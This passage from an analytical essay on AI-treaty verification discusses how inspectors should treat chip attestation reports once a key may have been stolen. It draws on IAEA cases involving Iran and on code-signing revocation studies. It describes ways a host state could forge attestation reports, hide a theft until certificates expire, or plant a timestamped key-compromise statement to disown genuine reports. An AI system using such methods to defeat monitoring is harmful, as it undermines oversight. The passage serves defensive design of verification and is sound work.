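Sample analysis established that the plutonium was separated no later than 1982. Radioactive material decays at a known rate, so a sample can contain evidence of its age. A copied key contains no evidence of when it was copied, which makes an old theft much harder to investigate than an old experiment.

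### Iran and the closed file

Iran is the hardest case because the Board had formally closed a file on it. In *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on work relevant to a nuclear bomb. The IAEA also reported that it had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material connected with it. That December, the Board noted the assessment and closed its consideration of the item, without clearing Iran of the earlier work.

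In 2019 the IAEA began asking about possible undeclared material at four other sites. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025), inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three. They didn't visit the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had cleared and levelled it years before.

The IAEA then stopped asking about two Iranian sites without changing its view of what had happened there, and an inspectorate with a stolen key might do the same. In January 2022 it told Iran that Lavisan-Shian was "no longer outstanding at that stage", because the site was gone, Iran wasn't providing information, and more work was unlikely to help. It still assessed that Iran had processed undeclared uranium there. In 2023 it treated the site at Marivan the same way, after Iran offered a possible explanation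 for the particles.

In June 2025 Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, gave a wider assessment in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He said that the three sites with the particles, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. He also said that Iran had not answered the IAEA's questions credibly and had tried to clean up the sites.

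Three days after Grossi's statement, on 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), neither mentions nor withdraws the closure of 2015. It identifies the breach as Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The Board could therefore declare a violation without reopening the file closed in 2015, because the failure to cooperate was recent, even though the questions concerned events two decades earlier.

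Iran argued for finality in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated a few days before the vote. Iran said that the new assessment clearly contradicted the 2015 resolution, and that reopening settled matters damages the IAEA's credibility. It also called the evidence forged, blamed Israel for supplying it, and suggested that saboteurs had planted the uranium particles. A host state confronted with an incriminating attestation report could make all of these claims.

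The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic*, found the argument about reopening unconvincing. It accepted that the new assessment connects the sites with the weapons work covered in 2015, but argued that the IAEA was now asking where nuclear material had gone, which the agency has a continuing duty to establish. This seems right, since a finding that closes one question shouldn't prevent inspectors from asking another about the same years. Still, Iran had some reason to see little difference between the two questions, since both concerned the same old programme.

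Iran and the IAEA each defended the finality of results that suited them. Iran had wanted other old matters left alone, but in 2024 it tried to reopen one. Inspectors had found a mismatch in 2022 in the accounts for 302.7 kilograms of uranium that a laboratory sent to a conversion plant. Iran submitted corrected figures in February 2024, and the IAEA treated the plant's accounts as settled. But the corrected figures showed that some uranium from experiments in the 1990s was unaccounted for at the laboratory. In October 2024, Iran said that the plant's accounts had to be revised again. The IAEA declined, replying that the figures matched its own measurements and that reopening them wouldn't resolve the gap at the laboratory.

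Later events in Iran show the limits of any finding. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A year later the Board, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), recalled its earlier finding and noted that the IAEA could no longer draw a conclusion about some of the material Iran had previously declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association thinks action there is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites on 19 November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections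 resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026).

### Seals, cameras and weak methods

The new facts about South Korea and Iran were mainly evidence of nuclear activity, such as particles and an admission. A stolen attestation key shows only that a tool for checking evidence may have failed, not whether anything happened that the tool should have revealed.

In the dispute over the laboratory, Iran argued in its communication that no uranium could be missing because the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. A seal can show that nobody has opened a container since an inspector closed it, but not that the contents matched the declaration when they went in. The IAEA found that the waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004, which is possible even if every seal worked. Similarly, an attestation signature can show that the right chip signed a report even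 when the report is false.

Cameras provide a closer comparison. Iran removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to a summary of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency then lost "continuity of knowledge" about matters such as the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This means it no longer had an unbroken record of what happened to equipment and material. The IAEA knows when this gap began, and recordings from before the removal are as good as they ever were. If someone copies a key, the equipment keeps running and reports keep arriving, so the inspectorate doesn't know when its own gap began.

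The IAEA's treatment of states with very little nuclear material may be the most useful precedent. Many of these states have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual inspections. In 2004 the IAEA still drew conclusions for them, while admitting that its ability to check them was limited. Its Board approved a stricter version of the protocol in 2005. Twenty years later, some states had still not accepted it, and the IAEA announced that it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for them. Grossi said in June 2025 that there were 13 such states.

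Nobody had accused those 13 states of anything. The IAEA stopped drawing its earlier conclusion about them because it had decided that its evidence was too weak. An inspectorate could respond to a broken chip in the same way, at least for new reports.

### Re-examining, lowering confidence and declaring a violation

When an attack becomes public, the inspectorate can re-examine its evidence, lower its stated confidence in a finding, or declare a violation. Each response requires a different amount of evidence, and much of the argument for letting findings stand is an objection to treating all three as the same. If a host state expects any review to end in an accusation, it will oppose the review.

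| Response | What should be enough to justify it | In the thirty-report example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examine the evidence | A credible flaw in the chips | All 30 months |
| Lower the stated confidence | Too little sound evidence left to support the finding | Probably October of year 2 to June of year 3, unless other evidence covers those months |
| Declare a violation | Evidence of forbidden work, or of another breach such as knowingly submitting a forged report | No month so far |

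In its June 2025 resolution on Iran, the IAEA Board of Governors found in one paragraph that Iran's failure to cooperate was non-compliance, and in another that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The Board did not treat this gap in the inspectors' knowledge as a finding that Iran had built a bomb or was building one.

Lower confidence can still have serious consequences. The Board also found that the IAEA's inability to give assurance raised questions for the Security Council. A host state would have good reason to fear an "undetermined" result if other governments were likely to treat it as a finding of guilt. The agreement could limit this risk by stating that a month marked undetermined because of a chip flaw can lead to extra inspections but not penalties.

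Some findings go out of date. The IAEA sets targets for how often inspectors should check a stock of material, and by late summer 2025 its check of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue, according to the IAEA (2025). A finding that the uranium was in a certain store in June is weak evidence of where it is in September. A finding that a site ran no forbidden training in March doesn't have this problem, because it covers only a past period. But the number of chips a state has and the models it is storing can change, so findings about them need regular renewal, and finality is a poor reason to keep relying on old ones.

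Iran's case also suggests how re-examination could work without proof of what happened years ago. The agreement could require every host state to cooperate when an attack casts doubt on past reports, by handing over the records it promised to keep and letting inspectors interview staff. Refusing would itself be a breach, with a known date and many witnesses. The duty has to be limited to what the state can provide, or a rival could demand records that never existed and call their absence a violation.

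### Writing a reopening clause

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes that all verification tools are imperfect and often have to be combined. States that sign an AI agreement should therefore assume that some of their evidence will fail, and decide in advance what happens to the findings that relied on it.

Article 61 is a reasonable starting point, but its conditions need changing. Under the ICJ's rule, a state has to apply for a review, and the state that knows most may be the one that stole the key, so the clause could let the inspectorate start a review itself. A published method for extracting keys could be enough to open a review, but changing a finding would still require evidence about the site or the key. Until the review ends, the finding would stand, with a public note that it is under review.

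The "decisive" condition would be easier to apply if inspectors recorded what evidence each finding relied on. If the inspectorate had written in October of year 2 that it relied on the attestation report and a rerun of sampled jobs, and that the rerun alone would have been enough, the finding would stand despite the theft of the key. If it had written that the report was essential, the finding would immediately lose its support. Inspectors would make that judgement before they knew which evidence would fail, so it would also be harder to accuse them of bias.

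Time limits need the most thought. South Korea's false inventory came to light almost 22 years after it was filed, so a ten-year limit would have prevented anyone from reopening a finding based on it, though the IAEA could still have reported the experiment as a new finding. An AI agreement could perhaps accept a shorter period than a nuclear one, because plutonium from 1982 is still usable, while a model trained ten years ago would probably be obsolete. But the period can't be very short. AMD's Milan processors went on sale in March 2021, and researchers published a way to extract their root secret more than five years later. A three-year limit would have closed the oldest findings before anyone had publicly shown the attack was possible.

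## Can the theft be dated when the key's holder is the suspect?

If everyone knew the day a thief copied the attestation key, the four views would lead to similar results. The inspectorate would keep the timestamped reports from before that day and look for other evidence about the months after it. But usually only the thief knows the day, and the thief may be the host state. Supporters of a cut-off date believe investigators can still estimate the day closely enough, while supporters of rejecting everything believe they can't. Supporters of the other two views try to avoid the question.

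The best field evidence on dating a theft comes from software signing. Thieves have stolen keys from many software publishers, and antivirus companies collect the malware that the thieves sign with those keys.

### How often the date is wrong in software signing

In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,216,113 signed Windows files that at least three antivirus engines had flagged as malicious. To identify stolen keys, they relied mainly on the reasons certification authorities gave for revoking certificates. They then added certificates that shared a public key or a nearly identical owner's name with one they had already labelled. They identified 284 certificates with stolen keys, 159 of them by this second step. The labels therefore depend largely on the authorities' stated reasons, which Kotzias and colleagues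 had found unreliable in 2015.

For 1,354 revoked certificates, the researchers had malicious files with timestamps, which let them compare each revocation date with the earliest known abuse of the certificate. In 322 cases (23.8%), the certificate authority had chosen a date that was too late, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. An earlier count by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras in 2017 found a similar error rate, 7 out of 27.

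The authorities had given 941 of the 1,354 certificates a hard revocation, which can't be too late because it rejects everything the key signed. All 322 errors must therefore be among the other 413 certificates. When an authority picked a later cut-off, it was too late about 78% of the time, far above the overall rate.

This error rate covers more than thefts, because the 1,354 certificates include ones that criminals obtained with false identities. The comparison also can't detect a date that is too early, which would invalidate legitimate software. It probably understates how often the authorities chose a date that was too late, because it uses the earliest abuse anybody found, and a thief must have had the key before using it.

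Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with a stolen key was first detected an average of 66 days after signing on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. For malware signed with certificates that criminals had obtained in another company's name, the average was only 25 days. After the theft, 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless files, presumably because the owners kept releasing software without noticing the theft. An investigator can't look for the day when the owner's signatures stop and the thief's begin, because the two overlap.

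A revocation list gives the date from which software should distrust a certificate, but not the day the authority added the entry. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, therefore downloaded 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017 and noted when each new entry appeared. For 254 certificates that had signed malware, the entry appeared an average of 171 days after the malware was first detected. The median was 38 days, and a few very long delays, the longest of 1,553 days, raised the average.

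Kim and colleagues also checked 891 soft revocations and found that authorities had dated 45 of them after the first known malware, by between one day and 1,019 days. As a result, 250 malicious files remained valid, though a summary table in the same paper gives 62 certificates and 402 files. The 5% error rate is not directly comparable with the much higher later figures, because the 891 were revoked certificates in general, while Zhao and colleagues looked only at certificates that had signed malicious files.

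To estimate how much abuse nobody had noticed, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one source sees n₁ abused certificates, another sees n₂, and p certificates appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / p

For example, if one company sees 100 certificates, another sees 60 and they have 20 in common, the estimate is 300, although the two lists together contain only 140. In the real data, the estimate averaged 2.74 times the number of certificates the two sources had seen. This estimate is a lower bound because security companies share samples, which makes the overlap larger than chance would. Because so much abuse goes unseen, the first forgery investigators find is unlikely to be the first one the thief made.

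### What carries over to chips

The percentages don't apply to forged attestation reports. Malware has to run on victims' computers, where antivirus programs can recognise it by what it does, but a forged report goes to one recipient and does nothing harmful that a scanner could detect. A state also needs only one forgery a month, while criminals may sign thousands of files. Kim and colleagues couldn't make a reliable estimate for the last week of their study because one of their two sources had recorded only one certificate, and an inspectorate looking for forged reports could have that problem every week.

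The 66-day average is also a poor guide to the compromise window. It starts when the thief signs, so it leaves out any time the thief spent holding the key without using it. And it covers only malware that antivirus engines eventually detected.

Investigators who date a key's theft by the earliest abuse they have found will tend to date it too late, whether the key signs software or attestations. This happened in software signing even though many companies were searching for abuse and the keys' owners had every reason to help. Dating the theft of an attestation key should be harder, and an inspectorate that chose a cut-off in the same way should expect to keep some forgeries.

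### Certificates that nobody can revoke

An authority may also find out about a theft too late to record any date. It has to sign its revocation lists, and Windows by default expects the signature to come from the intermediate certificate that issued the revoked one. Intermediate certificates expire, and a European standard that some authorities follow requires them to destroy the private key at expiry. The authority then can't sign a new list. Malware that a thief signed and timestamped before the expiry still has a valid signature, because the certificates were valid at the time.

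Zhao and colleagues call these ghost certificates. They found 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, of which 3,789 (39%) were ghost certificates. The usual cause was an expired issuer, though 411 came from authorities that had closed down. One certificate, issued in 2016, signed more than 60 harmless files and then malware, including a file linked to the hacking group APT27. The authority confirmed that it could no longer revoke the certificate. Windows blocks that file but still accepts other malware signed with the same certificate.

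A chip maker could face the same problem. If its intermediate certificate expires in year 4 and investigators discover the theft in year 5, the chip maker may have no way to publish a revocation date that the inspectorate's software will recognise. A host state that stole its own key would gain by hiding the theft until the certificate expired. Zhao and colleagues recommend that Windows stop tying revocation lists to the certificates used for signing, so that certificate authorities can replace the keys for those lists separately. States could require the same separation from a chip maker, or let the inspectorate keep its own list of distrusted keys.

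Entries can also disappear from revocation lists. Kim and colleagues saw 278 certificates appear on a list and later vanish. One authority explained that a flaw in its system had removed certificates after they expired. An inspectorate should therefore save every list on the day it appears.

### When the owner is no longer the victim

A software publisher whose key is stolen wants the cut-off date to be right, because malware keeps running under its name if the date is too late, and customers' computers reject its own programs if the date is too early. The publisher can also help the authority, since it knows which files it signed.

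In an inspection, the corresponding records belong to the host state, which may have extracted the key itself. The theft date the state would prefer depends on what is in the reports.

| Who is arguing | What the disputed report shows | The theft date that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A host state that forged the report | Only permitted work | After the report, or never |
| An honest host state | Only permitted work | After the report, or never |
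| A host state that wants to disown a genuine report | Forbidden work | Before the report |
| A rival that wants to discredit the host state's record | Only permitted work | Before the report |
| A rival that wants the report to count | Forbidden work | After the report, or never |

The first two rows matter most. An honest host state wants to keep its clean reports, so it argues for the same late theft date as a host state that forged its reports. The inspectorate therefore can't tell the two apart by the date they argue for.

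Even an admission that hurts the host state's own case is good evidence only that the theft happened no later than the admitted date, and no evidence that it didn't happen earlier. In the thirty-report example, the state could admit that somebody had the key from 1 October of year 2, and so give up nine clean reports. But if it had really taken the key in early March, the admission would protect any forgeries from March to September.

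Either side can also allege a theft that never happened. A host state can blame a foreign forger for an incriminating report, and a rival can say that the host state forged the clean reports. Nobody can disprove either claim by examining the chip. The chip maker isn't a neutral witness either, because an early theft date would put more of its customers' records in doubt, and its own government may be a rival of the host state.

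### An earliest date and a latest date

Evidence about a theft rarely gives a single day. It usually gives a limit on one side, so it helps to write

a ≤ t0 ≤ b

where t0 is the theft, a is the earliest date on which it could have happened, and b is the latest. If a report provably existed before a, the thief can't have signed it. If it dates from after b, somebody else had the key by then. Between a and b, nobody can say.

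The two limits come from different kinds of evidence. A forged report, a leaked key or a confession sets b, because the thief must have had the key by then. To set a, the inspectorate needs evidence that nobody had the key yet, which is much harder to find, but it can clear an old report only by using a. The authorities that Zhao and colleagues studied used b as their cut-off whenever they relied on the earliest known abuse, as does an inspectorate that uses 1 October in the thirty-report example.

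If the owner cooperates, using b may be a reasonable risk, because a criminal who steals a publisher's key usually wants to use it before anyone notices. But a state might copy a key as soon as it learned how and keep it until it needed a forgery.

### Delivery records, seals and keys that destroy themselves

The delivery date is the easiest to defend as the earliest possible date of the theft. A host state can't extract a key from a chip it doesn't have, and the chip maker's shipping records don't depend on the host state's honesty. This reasoning fails if somebody copied the key at the factory. Even if nobody did, the site produced all of its reports after delivery, so this date gives no grounds for trusting any of them.

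Custody records can rule out earlier dates for the theft. Suppose inspectors had sealed the servers in the thirty-report example on delivery and found every seal intact on 1 July of year 2. An attack like TEE.fail requires opening the server and attaching equipment, so nobody could have carried one out by that date. Reports 13 to 18 would be safe, and only reports 19 to 21 would fall between the last intact-seal check and the first sign of a theft. More frequent checks would narrow that gap.

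The seals would have to belong to the inspectorate, since a host state can falsify its own maintenance log. They also wouldn't reveal a software attack such as Foreshadow, which doesn't require opening the server. If the inspectorate doesn't know how the thief got the key, it has to consider every method that could have worked on that chip, including unpublished ones. If even one software attack is plausible, the theft could have happened as early as the server's delivery.

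Nuclear inspectors use equipment that does more than a seal. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, 2014) describes monitors that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built to watch containers of nuclear material. The monitors sit in the operator's facility, and their designers treat the operator as an adversary. A monitor that detects an attempt to get inside it destroys its keys and switches to a default key. The inspectorate recognises the default key in the next message and knows that somebody may have tampered with the device.

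An attack on such a device would reveal when it happened, unlike copying a key from an ordinary chip. As long as messages signed with the original key keep arriving, the inspectorate has some reason to think nobody has opened the monitor. This isn't conclusive, because an attacker who copied the key without setting off the sensor could go on signing with it. Coram and colleagues acknowledge that "an adversary's capabilities are always improving".

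They also consider an attack on the first day. If a new monitor sends its public key over the operator's network, the operator can replace it with its own and forge everything from then on. The inspectorate would never have had the right key, so there would be no theft to put a date on. They propose setting up the monitor somewhere secure, such as the inspectorate's headquarters, where a device the inspectorate controls signs the public key. For AI chips, the chip maker's certificate serves the same purpose, so the inspectorate has to trust the factory instead.

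### Counters, surprise visits and captured tools

Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, lists two protections for another Sandia monitor: a counter that goes up with every signed message, and a case that destroys the private key when somebody tampers with it. A counter in an AI chip could help date the first forgery, which is arguably more useful than dating the theft because a copied key does no damage until somebody signs with it.

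Suppose inspectors visit at the end of September of year 2, when the chip's counter shows 21 signatures and the archive contains 21 reports. The following June, the counter shows 25, but the archive contains 30 reports. The chip didn't sign at least five of the reports added after the September visit.

A careful host state could keep the numbers equal by letting the chip sign an honest report of the forbidden work each month, discarding it, and submitting a forgery with the same number. The count would be correct at every visit, so the chip would also need to keep a hash chain of its reports.

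An unannounced challenge could also mislead. If the inspectorate sends a fresh nonce over the network and demands an immediate answer, a host state with a copy of the key can answer from any computer. To be sure the chip itself is answering, the inspectors have to be in the building and connected directly to it. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the chip still has its key, not that there is no copy.

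Surprise visits are better evidence of what the site is doing. If a host state ran forbidden work on 30% of days, the chance that twelve visits on random days would all miss it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. This works against a dishonest host state if inspectors can reach the chips before anyone can swap the forbidden job for a permitted one. An hour's delay at the gate might be long enough to make the swap. The visits would support the findings for those months, but they wouldn't date the theft.

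Captured tools are easy to misinterpret because they give only a latest possible date for the theft. If a defector brings out a file containing the key, somebody had the key by the day the defector left. The file's recorded date is weak evidence, because the host state or the defector's new employer could have changed it. An outside supplier's receipt for the extraction equipment is better, but the host state may have owned an earlier set. Captured tools therefore can't show that an old report was signed before the theft. They may justify distrusting more reports, though a hostile government could have planted the tools.

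Someone who has the key can prove it without having to be trusted. They can sign a statement that no correctly working chip would produce, as TEE.fail did with nonsensical measurements, and have a timestamping authority date it. This proves that somebody had the key by that day, no matter who presents the statement. It doesn't identify the thief, and a rival that presented such a statement would have to explain how it got it.

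A host state could use this to prepare a way to discredit later reports. It could extract its own key in January, sign and timestamp an absurd statement, and keep the statement secret. If a genuine report from March later proved damaging, the state could release the statement, apparently from an anonymous source, as proof that a thief had the key before March. The timestamp would be genuine, and it would correctly show that the key had been extracted by then. An agreement could make this trick less useful by requiring any state that learns of a stolen key to report it within days. Evidence that surfaced only after a damaging report would then count for little against that report.

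### Making the date matter less

Gustavus Simmons, working at Sandia National Laboratories during the Cold War, assumed that both sides would cheat if they could. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) considers a system that collects data in one country (the host) so that another (the monitor) can tell whether the host is keeping a treaty. Each side distrusts the other, and third countries may have to judge between them.

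His solution chains two or more private authentication channels, so that each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. An undetectable forgery would require all the participants to collude. The participants don't have to keep any of the data secret from each other, so the host can read everything that leaves its territory. No participant acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data.

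Each of these properties bears on a stolen key. If a forger needs every key, and t₁ to tₙ are the dates on which the forger obtains each of them, the first possible forgery comes at

T = max(t₁, …, tₙ)

The inspectorate then doesn't have to date the theft of the host state's key. If it can show that any one of the keys was still safe in December, nobody forged the reports from before December. Each member state could rely on its own key, which it knew most about. A host state couldn't discredit an incriminating report by publishing its own key, since the other keys would still protect the report.

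An AI chip signs with one key, certified by one company, so states would have to add the other signers. Those signers would need to receive the report directly from the chip, because if the host state's network carried it, they might countersign a forgery, as a timestamping authority would. The signing devices would also have to be different enough that one attack couldn't steal every key.

Simmons assumes that the data collection system works, and deals only with later forgery, alteration and replay of the data. His approach therefore doesn't cover the Mior attack, in which the right chip signs a false report. For the attacks it does cover, it is the most promising answer to a dishonest host state, because it replaces an unanswerable question about the host state's key with a question about keys held by other parties.

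### What the nuclear test-ban network does

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and many of the states that host them distrust one another. A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key signatures for monitoring with many participants. If the sender and receiver shared a secret key instead, either could have produced any given message, and a third state couldn't tell which one did.

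The network still relies on signatures. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announces a course, scheduled for April 2026, to teach station staff how to generate key pairs and request certificates.

Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* explains how a distributed system can spread trust among rival states, so that no single person can carry out a step that the rest of the system depends on. The paper doesn't name the organisation they worked with, but the description fits the test-ban network. A team at the station generates the key pair and sends the public key, signed by the observers present, to a central office. A minimum number of operators at the office must approve the key before the authority issues a certificate. A station can replace its key only on a command signed by several authorised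 people.

If a station starts to sign with a key that nobody authorised, verification fails, and the organisation suspends its data until a team has visited the station and restored it to a trusted state. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) similarly says that the data centre won't use data with failed signatures to detect events. It adds that revocation lists record the dates for which certificates are valid.

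These rules cover data signed with the wrong key. A thief who copies a station's real key produces signatures that pass, so nothing triggers the suspension. Neither document explains what to do with data that the key signed before anyone discovered the theft, so the designer of an AI agreement has no test-ban rule to copy for that case.

The gap matters less for explosions because stations in other countries can also detect them. Sandia National Laboratories describes checking each station's signals against the rest of the network, in addition to verifying signatures. *Putting the CTBT into practice* gives the example of the Arctic and the Mediterranean, where underwater coverage is limited but seismic stations on land can pick up signals that pass from the sea into the ground. A host state that forged one station's record of an explosion would also have to alter the records of stations in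 other countries. Crawford and Chadwick likewise expect the evidence from overlapping sites to keep its weight when a few sites' signatures are compromised.

A forbidden training run produces no seismic signal that other countries could detect. Nearly all the evidence of it stays inside one data centre, under the control of the state that might have run it. The AI inspectorate would have to create overlapping evidence deliberately, using several devices at the same site that belong to different parties.

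### Who has to prove what

Every party has a reason to prefer one date over another, so no party should be able to move the date in its own favour with evidence that only it controls. The burden of proof therefore depends on the claim being made.

A host state that wants a clean report to keep its full weight should have to show that the key was still safe when the chip signed the report. It could use the inspectorate's seals, a second signer's key or a tamper-detecting device as evidence, but not its own access logs. If it can't show this, the report no longer counts as evidence for the month it covers, but the failure isn't a sign of guilt.

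A host state that wants to disown an incriminating report should have to show evidence that somebody else had the key before the report was signed. A published flaw shouldn't be enough by itself, because then any state could disown its earlier reports whenever a flaw was published. The inspectorate should also consider how it got the report. If the host state submitted it in the usual way and raised no objection, a foreign forgery is a poor explanation, since the state had a chance to compare the report with what its chips had produced. If a rival or an anonymous source supplied it after the attack became public, a frame-up is quite plausible, and the inspectorate should look for other evidence before relying on it.

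A government that accuses the host state of stealing the key should have to prove it to get a finding of violation, but not to have the clean reports given less weight. Supporters of finality require proof in both cases.

An obvious objection to these rules is that they create a presumption against the host state. The inspectorate might treat the key as possibly stolen when it reads a clean report from May, and as presumably safe when it reads an incriminating one from June. Both assumptions can be right. The presumption is justified because the host state has custody of the chip and is usually the only party that could have protected or monitored the key, but it is tolerable only if it leads to extra inspections and not to penalties.

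An honest host state could still fairly complain that, if the agreement provided no seals and no second signer, it had no way to meet its burden of showing that its key was safe in May. States should settle which protections the agreement will provide when they sign it, and a state that expects to comply has good reason to ask for the inspectorate's seals on its own servers. The chips in the thirty-report example have neither protection, so the earliest date that would hold up against a suspected host state is the day of delivery. None of the 30 clean reports would keep its full weight, not even the nine that a cut-off of 1 October would have saved.
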